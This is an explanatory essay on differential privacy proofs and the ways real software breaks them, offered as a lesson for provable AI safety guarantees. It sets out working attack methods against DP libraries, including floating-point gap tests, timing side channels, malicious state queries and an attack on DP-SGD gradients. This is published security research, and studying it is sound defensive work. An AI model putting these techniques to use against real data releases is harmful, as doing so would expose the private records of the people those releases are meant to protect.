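# What broken differential privacy software shows about provable safety guarantees for AI

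## What a differential privacy theorem promises and what it assumes

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group of people while revealing little about any one of them. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. Researchers already knew that deleting names from a dataset protects very little. Latanya Sweeney had matched nameless medical records to public voter rolls, and Irit Dinur and Nissim had proved that accurate enough answers to enough statistical questions let anyone rebuild most of the underlying database. DP adds random noise to the answers, and a theorem determines how much. The US Census Bureau uses DP to publish tables, and technology companies have adopted it too.

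Unlike older methods such as removing names, DP comes with a theorem. The theorem gives a numerical limit on how much any observer can learn about one person from a release, whatever the observer already knows. But the theorem is about mathematical objects, and somebody has to turn them into a program. Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025) call the common pitfalls of that step "privacy hazards" in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Most of these hazards correspond to an assumption in the proofs, and one of the proofs is short enough to go through in full.

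### The definition

Take a dataset D with records about many people. A dataset D′ is a neighbour of D if the two differ in one person's data. A mechanism M is the randomized procedure whose output the owner of the data releases. It satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, for two numbers epsilon and delta, if for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

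The probabilities refer only to the mechanism's own randomness. The data are fixed.

When delta is zero, one person's data can raise or lower the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. The bound holds in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped. For small epsilon, the factor is close to 1 + ε.

Delta is an additive allowance on top of the epsilon bound, and it has to be very small. A program that publishes each record in full with probability 1/n, where n is the number of people in the dataset, satisfies the definition with epsilon 0 and delta 1/n, yet it exposes one person per run on average. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) therefore recommend a delta below 1/n in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. With the usual noise mechanisms, delta is roughly the probability that the protection turns out weaker than the epsilon bound, which need not mean that anyone's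 record is published in full.

### The Laplace mechanism

The amount of noise a query needs depends on how much one person's data can change its result. The sensitivity Δ of a query f is the largest value of |f(D) − f(D′)| over all pairs of neighbouring datasets D and D′. A count of patients with some illness has sensitivity 1, because adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1.

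The Laplace mechanism answers the query with f(D) + Y, where Y is a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale b = Δ/ε. This distribution has density (1/2b) · exp(−|y|/b), a peak at zero with tails that fall off exponentially on both sides. To prove that the mechanism satisfies DP with the chosen epsilon and with delta zero, write p(z) for the density of the output at z when the dataset is D, and p′(z) for the density when it is D′. Then

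p(z) / p′(z) = exp((|z − f(D′)| − |z − f(D)|) / b)

≤ exp(|f(D) − f(D′)| / b)

≤ exp(Δ/b) = e^ε.

The first inequality holds because the distances from z to two points can't differ by more than the distance between those points. The second follows from the definition of sensitivity, and the last equality follows from the choice of b. So p(z) ≤ e^ε · p′(z) at every z, and integrating both sides over any set S gives the inequality in the definition of differential privacy.

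Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain illness, with epsilon 0.5. An observer knows the status of every patient except one woman, so the observer knows that the true count is 101 if she has the illness and 100 if she does not. The hospital adds noise with scale 1/0.5 = 2, which puts the published figure within 6 of the true count about 95% of the time. A figure of 101 or higher is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely if the true count is 101 as if it is 100. A figure of 100 or lower is 1.65 times as likely if the true count is 100. The published figure is above 101 in 50% of runs if she has the illness and in 30% if she does not.

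That factor of 1.65 caps what the observer can learn. Mironov (2012) explains in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* that the definition is equivalent to saying that no output can shift the observer's odds between two neighbouring datasets by more than a factor of e^ε. With a factor of 1.65, an observer who starts out 50% sure that the woman is ill can end up at most 62% sure, and one who starts at 10% can reach only about 15%. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, express the same bound in terms of a statistical test for whether a person is in the data. At epsilon 0.5, a test that wrongly flags 5% of absent people can correctly flag only a little over 8% of those who are present. At epsilon 3 that cap reaches 100%, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

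DP limits only the difference that the woman's own record makes to the hospital's statistics, so someone may still infer her illness. If the statistics show that most smokers of her age have it, an insurer who knows that she smokes can conclude that she probably does too, and could have done so even if her record had been left out.

### Gaussian noise, composition and DP-SGD

The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise instead. If the standard deviation is σΔ, a single release satisfies (ε, δ)-DP whenever ε < 1 and δ ≥ (4/5) · exp(−(σε)²/2). For the hospital's count, with an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of one in 100,000, the standard deviation is about 9.5, against 2.8 for Laplace noise. Gaussian noise is worth using when a system answers many queries, because it has lighter tails and its privacy loss adds up more slowly.

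Under the basic composition theorem, a series of releases from the same data satisfies DP with an epsilon and a delta equal to the sums of the separate epsilons and deltas. If the hospital answers its one question ten times with fresh noise, epsilon rises from 0.5 to 5 and the factor of 1.65 becomes 148. The guarantee weakens because averaging the ten answers cancels much of the noise. Operators therefore set a privacy budget, a total epsilon and delta that all releases together may not exceed. Later use of a released figure doesn't count against this budget, provided the reader does not go back to the raw data.

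Abadi and colleagues used these pieces to train neural networks with an algorithm called DP-SGD. At each step, DP-SGD takes a random sample of training examples and computes a separate gradient (the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters) for each one. It then clips the gradients, shrinking any that are longer than a fixed length, and adds Gaussian noise to their sum. Clipping provides the sensitivity bound that gradients otherwise lack, and an accounting procedure combines the privacy loss from all the steps.

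The accounting method makes a large difference to epsilon. For the same algorithm and noise over 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues obtained an epsilon of 9.34 from the best composition theorem then in the literature and 1.26 from a sharper one of their own. An epsilon is therefore the best bound someone has proved, and the true leakage may be lower. It may also be higher if the program that ran differs from the one in the proof.

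### What the proof takes for granted

Every line of the Laplace proof is correct. As a description of a computer program, though, it relies on at least six assumptions.

The density p(z) is positive at every real number z, so the ratio p(z)/p′(z) is always finite. But Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020) point out in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* that a finite computer cannot represent a sample from a continuous distribution. Mironov showed that the rounding in ordinary floating-point arithmetic can reveal the true answer. If an output is possible under D but impossible under D′, the ratio is infinite and no finite epsilon can bound it.

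Y has to be random, and the observer must not be able to predict it. Every useful DP algorithm needs randomness. If a deterministic program gives different answers on two datasets, then changing the first dataset into the second one record at a time must change the answer at some step. An observer who knows all the other records then learns something about the record changed at that step. Real programs draw their noise from pseudo-random generators, which stretch a short secret seed into a long stream of numbers. Anyone who recovers the seed can subtract the noise. With a cryptographic generator, the best available guarantee is weaker than the theorem's, because it holds only against observers with limited computing power.

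The step from |f(D) − f(D′)| to Δ requires a correct sensitivity bound, which a person or program has to work out for each query. Suppose the hospital mistakenly counts visits instead of patients, and the woman came five times. Her data can now change the count by 5. Even if the noise generator works correctly, noise with scale 2 then caps the probability ratio at e^2.5, about 12, instead of the 1.65 the hospital believes it has.

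Sensitivity in turn depends on what "neighbouring" means. Abadi and colleagues treat two datasets as neighbours if one contains an extra record. This is the add-or-remove relation, also called "unbounded DP" in *A glossary of differential privacy terms*. Canonne and colleagues keep the size of the dataset fixed and replace one record with another. The choice doesn't affect the sensitivity of a single count, but it does affect that of a histogram, because removing a person changes one bar by 1, while replacing a person can lower one bar and raise another, for a total change of 2. Laplace noise that gives a histogram epsilon under add-or-remove therefore gives it twice epsilon under replacement.

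The unit of protection can also vary. When Facebook released counts of what its users had done with shared web links, the guarantee covered single actions, such as one click or one "like", rather than everything a user had done. Kifer and colleagues, some of whom advised on that release, say that an epsilon of 0.001 per action amounts to roughly 1 for a user with 1,000 actions and 3 for a user with 3,000, though even that is somewhat weaker than true user-level protection. Facebook set its parameter so that 99% of users would have something close to user-level protection. The most active 1% had less, which a reader could not have known from the epsilon alone.

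The theorem also assumes that an observer sees only the program's outputs. The set S in the definition contains only outputs, which here are published figures. The proof does not account for how long the program ran, whether it crashed, or what it left in memory. Nor does it account for other releases from the same data, unless somebody has entered them in the privacy budget. Kifer and colleagues discuss systems that give each research group a separate budget. Each group's guarantee then holds only as long as the groups obey a contract that forbids them to pool their results.

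The last assumption is that the code carries out the algorithm in the proof. Kifer and colleagues write that privacy has to be proven "in some idealized model", and code review then checks that the system conforms to that model as closely as possible. Systems often deviate from the model. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 open-source DP libraries and found 13 violations that affected their theoretical guarantees.

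A real strength of DP is that the theorem holds whatever the observer already knows, whereas background knowledge defeated the earlier methods. The algorithm can also be public. The observer may know every record but one, and in the setting of DP-SGD may even have supplied the rest of the training data and may inspect the finished model's parameters. Nearly all the remaining conditions concern the software, the machine and the people who configure them.

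### The general form of such a guarantee

In every guarantee of this kind, the property holds if the system behaves like the model and the attacker sees only what the specification lists.

The idealized model is the mathematical object the theorem is about, which for the hospital is a true count plus a real-valued Laplace variable. The specification is the formal statement of the property, including what the attacker can see. Here it consists of the DP inequality with epsilon 0.5 and delta 0, a definition of neighbouring datasets, and an observer who reads one published figure. The implementation is the program that the hospital runs on its own machine.

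In computer security, the trusted computing base (TCB) is everything the proof does not check but that must work correctly for the property to hold. If the hospital has only the pencil-and-paper proof above, its TCB includes the random number generator, the arithmetic library, the code that computes sensitivities, the compiler, the operating system and the processor. A side channel is a route, not mentioned in the specification, by which information reaches an observer. Running time is the usual example.

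Good design can shrink the TCB. Kifer and colleagues recommend splitting a DP system into three layers. The first reads the raw data and computes exact answers and their sensitivities, the second adds noise and tracks the privacy budget, and the third turns the noisy results into whatever the user asked for. A bug in the third layer can produce wrong statistics but cannot leak private data, because that layer receives only noisy results. Privacy reviewers can mostly skip it, but they must check that it has no access to the raw data. Kifer and colleagues suggest running it on a separate server for this reason.

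The terms also separate two kinds of failure that need different repairs, though the theorem remains true in both. If the implementation departs from the model, the published figure itself can violate the DP inequality, and the code needs fixing. If the data leak through a side channel, such as the program's running time, the published figure may still satisfy the inequality, and someone has to widen the specification to cover that channel before a proof can help.

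Differential privacy (DP) is a useful test case for proving things about AI systems, as proposals for guaranteed-safe AI hope to do. The property is precise enough to state in one inequality, and the basic algorithms take only a few lines. People have also been attacking DP software for over a decade, starting with Mironov's work on Laplace noise. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) extended a similar attack to neural networks trained with DP-SGD.

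## Real numbers in the proof, floating-point numbers in the program

In the proof for the Laplace mechanism, the noise can take any real value, so every published figure could have come from either of two neighbouring datasets. A program uses floating-point numbers, usually in a 64-bit format called doubles. A double consists of a sign, an exponent and 53 significant binary digits, much like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Doubles are therefore close together near zero and further apart away from it. There are 2^52 of them between 1 and 2, and the same number between 2 and 4. Just above 1 they are 2^−52 apart, or about 2 × 10^−16, and the gap becomes twice as wide at each power of two. After every addition or multiplication, the processor rounds the exact result to the nearest double.

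An error in the sixteenth digit of a noisy count makes no difference to its readers, but it can destroy the privacy guarantee. Mironov illustrates this with a toy example in which a program adds noise to a count, but the noise is always an even number. An observer trying to tell whether the true count is 100 or 101 only has to check whether the published figure is even or odd, however large the noise is. Floating-point noise has a similar flaw in its last few digits.

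### How the attack works

To draw Laplace noise with scale λ, a program generates a uniform random number U between 0 and 1, computes −λ ln U, and attaches a random sign. With real numbers this is exactly right, because −λ ln U is greater than t when U is less than e^(−t/λ), which happens with probability e^(−t/λ), as the Laplace distribution requires. Mironov found this procedure or a close variant in PINQ, Airavat, Fuzz and GUPT, the four general-purpose DP systems then publicly available.

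Random number generators return only some of the doubles between 0 and 1. Python's returns multiples of 2^−53, and C#'s returns multiples of 1/(2^31 − 1), which makes about two billion values. The logarithm then turns these evenly spaced values into unevenly spaced ones. When the noise has scale 2, results between 1 and 2 come from values of U between about 0.37 and 0.61. Python's generator can return roughly 0.24 × 2^53 different numbers in that range. There are 2^52 doubles between 1 and 2, so at most 48% of them can come out as noise.

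These gaps are harmful because they fall in different places for the two datasets. Adding the true count shifts the whole pattern, and an unevenly spaced pattern does not line up with a shifted copy of itself. In one of Mironov's examples, epsilon is 1/3 and the count is either 0 or 1. The program can output 1.5 + 2 · 2^−52 only if the count is 1, and the next double up, 1.5 + 3 · 2^−52, only if the count is 0, although both numbers are 1.5 to fourteen decimal places.

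An observer who sees such a number can rule out one of the datasets with certainty. Holohan and Braghin (2021), in *Secure Random Sampling in Differential Privacy*, write the test as a short algorithm. The attacker subtracts a candidate count from the published figure to get the noise the program would have needed. The attacker then works back from that noise to U, rounds U to the nearest value the generator can return, and runs the program's formula on the rounded value. If the result differs from the published figure even in the last digit, the candidate is impossible.

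With counts of 0 and 1 and noise scales up to 3, Mironov found that a single output ruled out the wrong count at least 35% of the time. He also tried counts of 100 and 101 with a noise scale of one million (an epsilon of 10^−6). According to the theorem, an observer who starts out 50% sure of the count could end up at most 50.000025% sure, but the chance of ruling out one of the two counts entirely was almost 40%. The share of missing values stays about the same as noise increases, because more noise moves the results to a range where doubles are further apart.

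The attack is weaker when the count is large compared with the noise. Doubles near 100 are 64 times as far apart as doubles just above 1, so adding noise of scale 2 to a count of 100 rounds away the noise's last digits. With Python's generator, dozens of values of U then produce each double close to 100, and most of the gaps close. This protection is accidental and depends on the generator. C#'s generator produces only two billion values, far too few to reach the roughly 70 trillion doubles between 100 and 101.

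Mironov used the attack to copy a whole database out of PINQ, a query language that adds DP noise to every answer. He first asked how many records began with each character. Each query ruled out about 40% of the wrong counts, so a wrong count had less than a 1% chance of remaining after ten queries. Once he had the exact counts, he extended each prefix that occurred in the data by one character and repeated the process. He recovered all 18,000 or so records in fewer than 1,000 queries, with a total epsilon below 10^−6. The privacy budget did not prevent this, because the attack works just as well when each query uses almost none of it.

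### Where to round

The gaps show up only in the last digits, but removing those digits from the noise can make the problem worse. Mironov considered rounding the noise to multiples of 2^−32 before adding it. If the true answers are 0 and 1, both datasets can then produce exactly the same outputs, and the mechanism is private. But sensitivity is only an upper limit on how far apart the two answers can be. If they are 2^−33 apart, the two datasets have no possible output in common, and a single release always reveals which one was used.

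In *Preserving differential privacy under finite-precision semantics* (2013), Gazeau, Miller and Palamidessi found the same failure in fixed-point arithmetic, where numbers are evenly spaced and Mironov's attack does not work. If a program makes noise of scale 4 by multiplying standard noise by 4, the noise always ends in two zeros in binary, so adding it leaves the last two binary digits of the true answer unchanged. In multi-party computation, several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) criticises a line of work in this field for still ignoring the weaknesses of fixed-point noise.

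Another obvious repair, filling the gaps so that every double can come out as noise, fails because adding the noise to the true answer causes further rounding, which depends on that answer. If the answer is 0, the published figure is the noise itself, with all its digits. If the answer is 1, the published figure is always a multiple of 2^−53. Noise below −0.5 is already a multiple of 2^−53, because doubles of that size are at least that far apart, and it remains one when 1 is added. With any other noise the sum is at least 0.5, where every double is a multiple of 2^−53. A figure that is not a multiple of 2^−53 therefore rules out a true answer of 1. Mironov calculated that with noise of scale 1 and a true answer of 0, about 20% of outputs fall between 0 and 0.5, and at least half of those are not multiples of 2^−53.

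Rounding after the addition does work. Mironov's snapping mechanism first clamps the true answer to a fixed range from −B to B. It then adds Laplace noise, rounds the sum to the nearest multiple of Λ, the smallest power of two that is at least λ, and clamps the result to the same range. The possible outputs are then the same for every dataset. Each output also comes from a wide interval of values of U, and floating-point errors move the ends of that interval by a tiny fraction of its length, so the probability of each output is almost exactly what the real-number calculation gives.

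For a query with sensitivity 1, Mironov proved that the snapping mechanism satisfies DP with

ε = 1/λ + 2^−49 · B/λ and δ = 0,

provided that λ < B < 2^46 · λ. The proof also requires a generator that can return every double between 0 and 1 with the right probability, and a logarithm that is correct to the last digit. For a hospital that publishes a patient count with λ = 2 and B = 10,000, the extra term is about 10^−11. But the hospital can now publish only even numbers. That is safe here, unlike in the toy example, because counts of 100 and 101 can both lead to the same even numbers. The loss of detail grows with the noise, and Holohan and Braghin point out that at an epsilon of 1/32 every output is a multiple of 32.

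### Precision-based attacks and interval refining

Partly because of these drawbacks, developers of DP libraries mostly devised their own defences. In *Precision-based attacks and interval refining*, Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues (2022) broke the defences used in IBM's diffprivlib, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP.

SmartNoise Core and OpenDP used a high-precision arithmetic library to generate noise without gaps, the repair Mironov had rejected ten years earlier. Diffprivlib followed Holohan and Braghin, who proposed leaving the gaps but making them take too much computation to find. Their program builds each noise value from four random numbers instead of one, so an attacker working backwards has to search about 2^159 combinations, more than the 2^128 keys of a standard encryption cipher.

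Haney and colleagues only checked whether the published figure was a multiple of 2^−53, which did not require recovering the random numbers. With noise of scale 1 and true answers of 0 and 1, about 25% of outputs in all three libraries revealed the true answer. Holohan and Braghin's calculation of how much computation the search takes may well be right, but it covers only attackers who try to recover the random numbers. Desfontaines's *Tiny bits matter* lists eight affected mechanisms in diffprivlib alone.

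SmartNoise Core and OpenDP turned floating-point noise off by default and warned anyone who turned it on that it might be unsafe. However, SmartNoise SQL, a tool built on top, turned it on automatically without the warning. SmartNoise Core also had a quantile function that was vulnerable even with floating-point noise off. The function randomly chooses an interval between two data points and then returns a random number inside it. With the data −1, 1, 1, the interval always starts at −1 and every output is a multiple of 2^−53, whereas with −1, 0, 1, the interval may start at 0, and outputs can then fall between those multiples.

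Haney and colleagues' own solution, interval refining, avoids adding noise to the answer at all. It draws the noisy answer directly from a Laplace distribution centred on the true answer, and it works with intervals instead of single numbers:

1. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1, which stands for all possible values of U.
2. It flips a coin to choose the lower or upper half.
3. It calculates the range in which the noisy answer must lie if U is anywhere in the chosen half.
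4. If every real number in that range rounds to the same double, it publishes that double. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.

The program doesn't need the exact real number, only enough of its digits to determine how it rounds. The range in step 3 involves a logarithm, which no computer can calculate exactly, so the program uses a library called Arb that returns guaranteed upper and lower bounds. If the bounds are too wide, the program flips more coins. The published figure has the same distribution as a perfect Laplace sample rounded to a double. Since rounding a private output can't make it less private, epsilon stays the same and delta stays at zero.

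Haney and colleagues' implementation flips 63 coins at a time and produces about 30,000 samples per second. Of 20 million samples, 98% needed one round and none needed more than two. But the attack works again if programmers draw a sample centred on zero and add it to the true answer themselves. They also can't always use the implementation inside a larger algorithm whose proof relies on exact Laplace noise, because the rounded version may lack a property that the proof uses.

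Google's differential privacy libraries draw noise from a discrete distribution and round to a fixed grid. This adds a small delta to the privacy guarantee, and the operator has to choose the grid in advance.

### Gaussian noise and the training of neural networks

Mironov's attack does not carry over directly to Gaussian noise, because many programs make Gaussian samples in pairs from two random numbers. One common procedure, the polar method, draws x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, computes r = x₁² + x₂², and tries again if r is zero or greater than 1. It then returns the two samples

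s₁ = x₁ · √(−2 ln r / r) and s₂ = x₂ · √(−2 ln r / r).

Jin and colleagues, in *Are We There Yet?*, noticed that an attacker who knows both samples can recover r. Squaring and adding the two equations gives s₁² + s₂² = −2 ln r, so r = exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2). If the generator returns multiples of 1/R, then r · R² must be a whole number. The attacker subtracts a candidate answer from the published figures, calculates r · R² from the remaining noise, and rejects the candidate if the result is not whole. To allow for rounding errors, they also tried 50 neighbouring doubles in each direction, so their test sometimes accepts a wrong candidate.

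The programming language Go instead multiplies a random integer by one of 128 constants listed in the source code. The attacker divides the noise by each constant and checks whether the result is a whole number. When Jin and colleagues tested this on a private count, they could guess in at least 76% of trials, and at least 99% of the guesses were right. With the samplers in NumPy and PyTorch, they could guess in 1.7% to 92.8% of trials, depending on the settings, and at least 89% of the guesses were right.

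They then attacked DP-SGD in Opacus, Facebook's library for private training, on a network learning to recognise handwritten digits. The attacker saw the noisy gradient from one batch of 64 images and had to decide which of two candidate batches, differing in one image, had produced it. The network had 26,010 parameters, each with its own noise, so the attacker tested all of them and chose the batch that fitted more of them. This worked up to 92.56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The success rate was higher at smaller epsilons, where the guarantee is supposed to be stronger.

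That figure comes from a case that favoured the attacker, in which all the images in one batch showed the same digit and the swapped image showed a zero. When both batches contained a mixture of digits and differed in one random image, the attack did no better than chance, because the two gradients were too similar. The attacker also knew every image in both batches and saw the gradients, as a central server does when it trains a model on data held by its clients. Someone with only the finished model sees much less. But the privacy guarantee in the DP-SGD theorem covers an attacker with all of this information and any pair of neighbouring batches, so one pair that an attacker can tell apart this reliably shows that the software did not satisfy the guarantee.

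Jin and colleagues also trained the network with discrete Gaussian noise, which takes values only on a fixed grid. With a fine enough grid, the network was as accurate as with ordinary Gaussian noise. But *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that the guarantees of continuous Gaussian noise do not automatically carry over to discrete Gaussian noise, and that many analyses of DP-SGD apply only to the continuous kind. The paper by Jin and colleagues also showed that discrete samplers can leak information through their running time.

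### Errors in the sum before any noise

Even with perfect noise, a program can fail because it adds up the data in floating-point arithmetic. If one person can change one entry in a list by at most 1, the sum of the list has sensitivity 1. Mironov gives an example in which the computed sum changes by 129.

The list starts with 2^30, a little over a billion, followed by 2^30 entries of −2^−23 each. Just below 2^30, doubles are exactly 2^−23 apart, so the program can subtract each small entry without error and gets the correct sum, 2^30 − 128. Now suppose one person's data raises the first entry by 1, to 2^30 + 1. Just above 2^30, doubles are twice as far apart, at 2^−22. Subtracting 2^−23 moves the total only halfway to the next double, and the processor rounds it back to where it was. This happens for every small entry, so the final sum is still 2^30 + 1. The two sums differ by 129, so noise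 that gives an epsilon of 0.5 for a sensitivity of 1 gives an epsilon of 64.5 here, which is effectively no protection.

Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022) note in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* that the example depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. If a person can replace an entry with any value in the list's range, even the ideal sensitivity is more than a billion, far above 129. But they found other examples without this limitation, and concluded that essentially all DP libraries underestimated the sensitivity of sums and added too little noise. Integer sums are also affected, because many programs wrap around to a large negative number when a total exceeds the largest integer the format can hold. One extra record can then change the result enormously. Casacuberta and colleagues discovered the problem while writing proofs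 for the components of OpenDP, and many of their proposed fixes need only small code changes.

### Small errors in value and large errors in distribution

In Mironov's attack on the noise, each output is very close to what exact arithmetic would have given, but DP limits probabilities, not errors in value. The program can output some doubles for a count of 100 that it cannot output for a count of 101. In the example with an epsilon of 10^−6, the set of all such doubles has a probability of almost 0.4 under the first dataset and zero under the second. No epsilon can allow that difference, so delta would have to be about 0.4. Rounding errors can also produce false robustness certificates for neural networks.

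Some departures from the ideal do much less damage, and measuring the error in probabilities helps identify them. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

Suppose that an ideal mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP and that, for every dataset, the output distribution of a program P is within total variation distance η of M's. Then for neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of outputs,

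Pr[P(D) ∈ S] ≤ Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + η

≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ + η

≤ e^ε · (Pr[P(D′) ∈ S] + η) + δ + η

= e^ε · Pr[P(D′) ∈ S] + δ + (1 + e^ε)η.

The first and third lines switch between the program and the ideal mechanism M, introducing an error term of η each time. The second line applies the DP guarantee for M. The program therefore satisfies DP with the same epsilon and a delta of δ + (1 + e^ε)η. If epsilon is 0.5 and η is one in a billion, delta grows by less than three in a billion.

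*Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (Bertazzi, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) applies this result to algorithms that draw approximate samples from a distribution by taking many random steps. If the algorithm gets arbitrarily close to its target distribution at a known rate, its operator can make the extra delta as small as needed by running it longer.

One flaw in ordinary Laplace samplers is harmless for the same reason. The smallest positive number Python's generator can give the formula is 2^−53, so noise with scale 2 can never exceed about 73.5. Anyone who saw a published figure of 174.4 would therefore know that the count was 101 and not 100. No finite epsilon alone allows for this, but the program produces such a figure less than once in 10^16 runs, so adding a tiny delta to the guarantee is enough.

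Ordinary floating-point error comes with no useful bound on η. The distance between a program's output and real-valued Laplace noise is always 1, the maximum, because the program returns only doubles, and a continuous distribution gives the entire set of doubles a probability of zero. The inequality above shows that no other ideal mechanism is a close match either. In Mironov's example, 0.4 ≤ (1 + e^ε)η, so η must be about 0.2 or more for any ideal mechanism with an epsilon of 10^−6 and a delta of zero. A number format with more digits would not help, because even if the generator gained digits as well, the errors in value would shrink but the share of missing values would stay about the same.

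Gazeau and colleagues therefore measure floating-point error with the ∞-Wasserstein distance instead. Two distributions are within distance τ if one can pair their outcomes so that the two in each pair are at most τ apart. Standard rounding-error analysis can bound this distance. That bound alone does not guarantee any privacy, because two distributions can be very close by this measure and still have no outcome in common.

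If a program rounds its final answer, a bound on the error in the unrounded result also bounds how much the probability of each published figure can change. Suppose the program rounds to multiples of 2, so that each published figure stands for an interval of length 2, and the unrounded result is never off by more than 10^−12. An error can then change the published figure only if the result lies within 10^−12 of the end of an interval. The probability of each figure therefore changes by no more than a few parts in a trillion, and epsilon grows by a similar amount.

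This argument requires a limit on the error for every result the program can publish. The error has no such limit far out in the tails, because the logarithm is so steep near zero that neighbouring values of U give very different amounts of noise. Gazeau and colleagues deal with this by having the program return a special value whenever the result falls outside a set range.

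## What an attacker can see besides the output

With careful rounding, a published figure can satisfy the DP inequality exactly. But an analyst who queries a live database can also time each answer, notice when the system refuses a query, and check how much of the privacy budget is left. The Laplace proof covers only the returned figures, so it would still hold for a program that added the right noise to the hospital's count but took an hour longer whenever the woman was ill.

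### Three attacks with malicious queries

PINQ and Airavat let outside analysts write their own code. Each system runs that code on each record separately, then sums the results and adds noise. In *Differential Privacy Under Fire* (2011), Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan assumed a hostile analyst who can reach the system only over a network. They wrote three short queries that look for one person's record.

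In the timing attack, the code returns 0 for every record but pauses for a second if it finds the target. The true sum is 0 either way, so the noisy answer reveals nothing, but the delay shows whether the target is in the database.

In the state attack, the code keeps a variable from one record to the next. It returns 0 until it finds the target, then 1 for that record and every later one. If the target is the 100th of 1,000 records, the sum is 901, but without the target it would be 0. The system adds noise for a sensitivity of 1, which is far too little to hide the difference.

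In the budget attack, the code runs an extra query when it finds the target, and that query uses some of the privacy budget. The analyst then checks how much is left.

In the state attack, the published figure itself violates the differential privacy inequality, because one person's record changes hundreds of results. In the other two attacks, the figure still satisfies the inequality, but information leaks in another way.

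PINQ was vulnerable to all three attacks. Its designers had foreseen such problems, and its download page warned users that the code was not secure. Airavat resisted the budget attack because it deducts the cost of a query before running it. It also stopped any query that tried to write to a shared variable, but it told the analyst that the query was not differentially private. An analyst could therefore write a query that tried to do this only if it found the target, and learn from the refusal that it had.

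Airavat was also vulnerable to the timing attack. Its designers replied that such a slow channel could carry very little information. That reply is reasonable if the analyst wants to copy a database, but one bit is enough to reveal whether a particular patient has a certain illness.

### Fuzz and the cost of constant time

Haeberlen and colleagues built a system called Fuzz to prevent all three attacks. Its query language has no shared variables, and it calculates how much of the privacy budget each query will use before it looks at the data. To prevent timing attacks, it allows the analyst's code exactly the same time on every record. Fuzz waits if the code finishes early, and if the code runs over, it stops the code and uses a default value the analyst chose beforehand.

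These default values can make an answer less accurate, but they don't weaken privacy. The code cannot carry information over from one record to the next, so changing one person's record changes at most one result. The default also lies within the range of results that Fuzz used to calculate the noise.

On an unprotected system, one malicious query took 1.3 seconds longer when the target was present. With Fuzz, the difference was less than a microsecond. Fuzz made three ordinary queries on 10,000 records take 2.5 to 6.8 times as long, and the slowest took 12.7 seconds. Queries still took longer on larger databases, so Fuzz had to treat the number of records as public. An observer who knows everyone else in the database can therefore tell whether the target has a record, but not what it contains.

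Four years later, *On Subnormal Floating Point and Abnormal Timing* (Andrysco, Kohlbrenner and colleagues, 2015) described another timing attack that broke Fuzz. Doubles closer to zero than about 2 × 10^−308 have a special format called subnormal, which many processors handle slowly. On one Intel processor, multiplying two normal numbers took 4 clock cycles, but multiplying by a subnormal number took over 200.

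Fuzz set a time limit for the code it ran on each record, but not for its own loop that added up the results. The loop went through every record regardless of the data, and the designers assumed that its running time depended only on the number of records. The attackers' query returned 10^−310 for the target and 0 for everyone else. Once the loop added the target's value, the running total was subnormal, which made every later addition slow. In a database of a million people, the query took an average of 50.49 seconds with the target in row 31 and 50.31 seconds without the target. The slowest run without the target was about 0.15 seconds faster than the fastest run with it.

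### Discrete noise and the clock

An ordinary analyst's query can also leak private data through timing if the time needed to generate the noise depends on the noise's value. This happened with the discrete samplers that developers adopted to stop floating-point leaks.

The simplest discrete Laplace sampler tosses a biased coin until it comes up heads. The number of tails becomes the size of the noise, and the program then picks a random sign. For the hospital's count with epsilon 0.5, the coin comes up heads about 39% of the time. If the published count is 103 and an observer learns from the running time that there were three tails, the noise was either 3 or −3, so the true count was 100 or 106. An observer who already knew that the count was 100 or 101 can then be certain that it was 100, which no finite epsilon allows.

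Canonne and colleagues, who published one such sampler, had considered its running time. The program rejects some candidates and tries again, and they argued that the number of rejections reveals nothing about the candidate it accepts. Jin and colleagues found the leak in the coin tosses that produce each candidate. In *Are We There Yet?* they also tested Google's sampler, which uses a binary search instead of coin tosses. The search takes longer to reach less likely values, so large noise again takes more time. For both samplers, the average time rose linearly with the size of the noise.

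They then attacked a private sum of credit amounts, using Google's sampler. The two candidate datasets differed only in whether one person had 5,000 credits or none. The attacker estimated the size of the noise from the running time and chose the dataset that better fitted that estimate. This worked 69.15% of the time at epsilon 1 and up to 99.65% at larger epsilons, the largest of which was 10.

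These success rates don't show that timing helped. An attacker who can't measure time can still guess whichever of the two possible true sums is closer to the published one. That guess is wrong only if the noise moves the sum more than halfway towards the other candidate, which happens with probability ½ · e^(−ε/2), so it is right 69.7% of the time at epsilon 1 and 99.66% of the time at epsilon 10. The link between time and noise is better evidence of a leak, because an observer who could measure the time precisely would break the guarantee completely.

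A more recent experiment did exceed the limit that DP sets. In *MammothDP*, Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026) timed a program that trains decision trees with an epsilon of 0.1. At that epsilon, a test that wrongly flags 0.2% of datasets without a certain record can correctly flag at most about 0.22% of those with it. Using only the running time, their test flagged 29%. They made the attack easy by training 30,000 trees on datasets of about three records, so that one extra record added a lot of work. One record's effect would probably be harder to detect in a large dataset.

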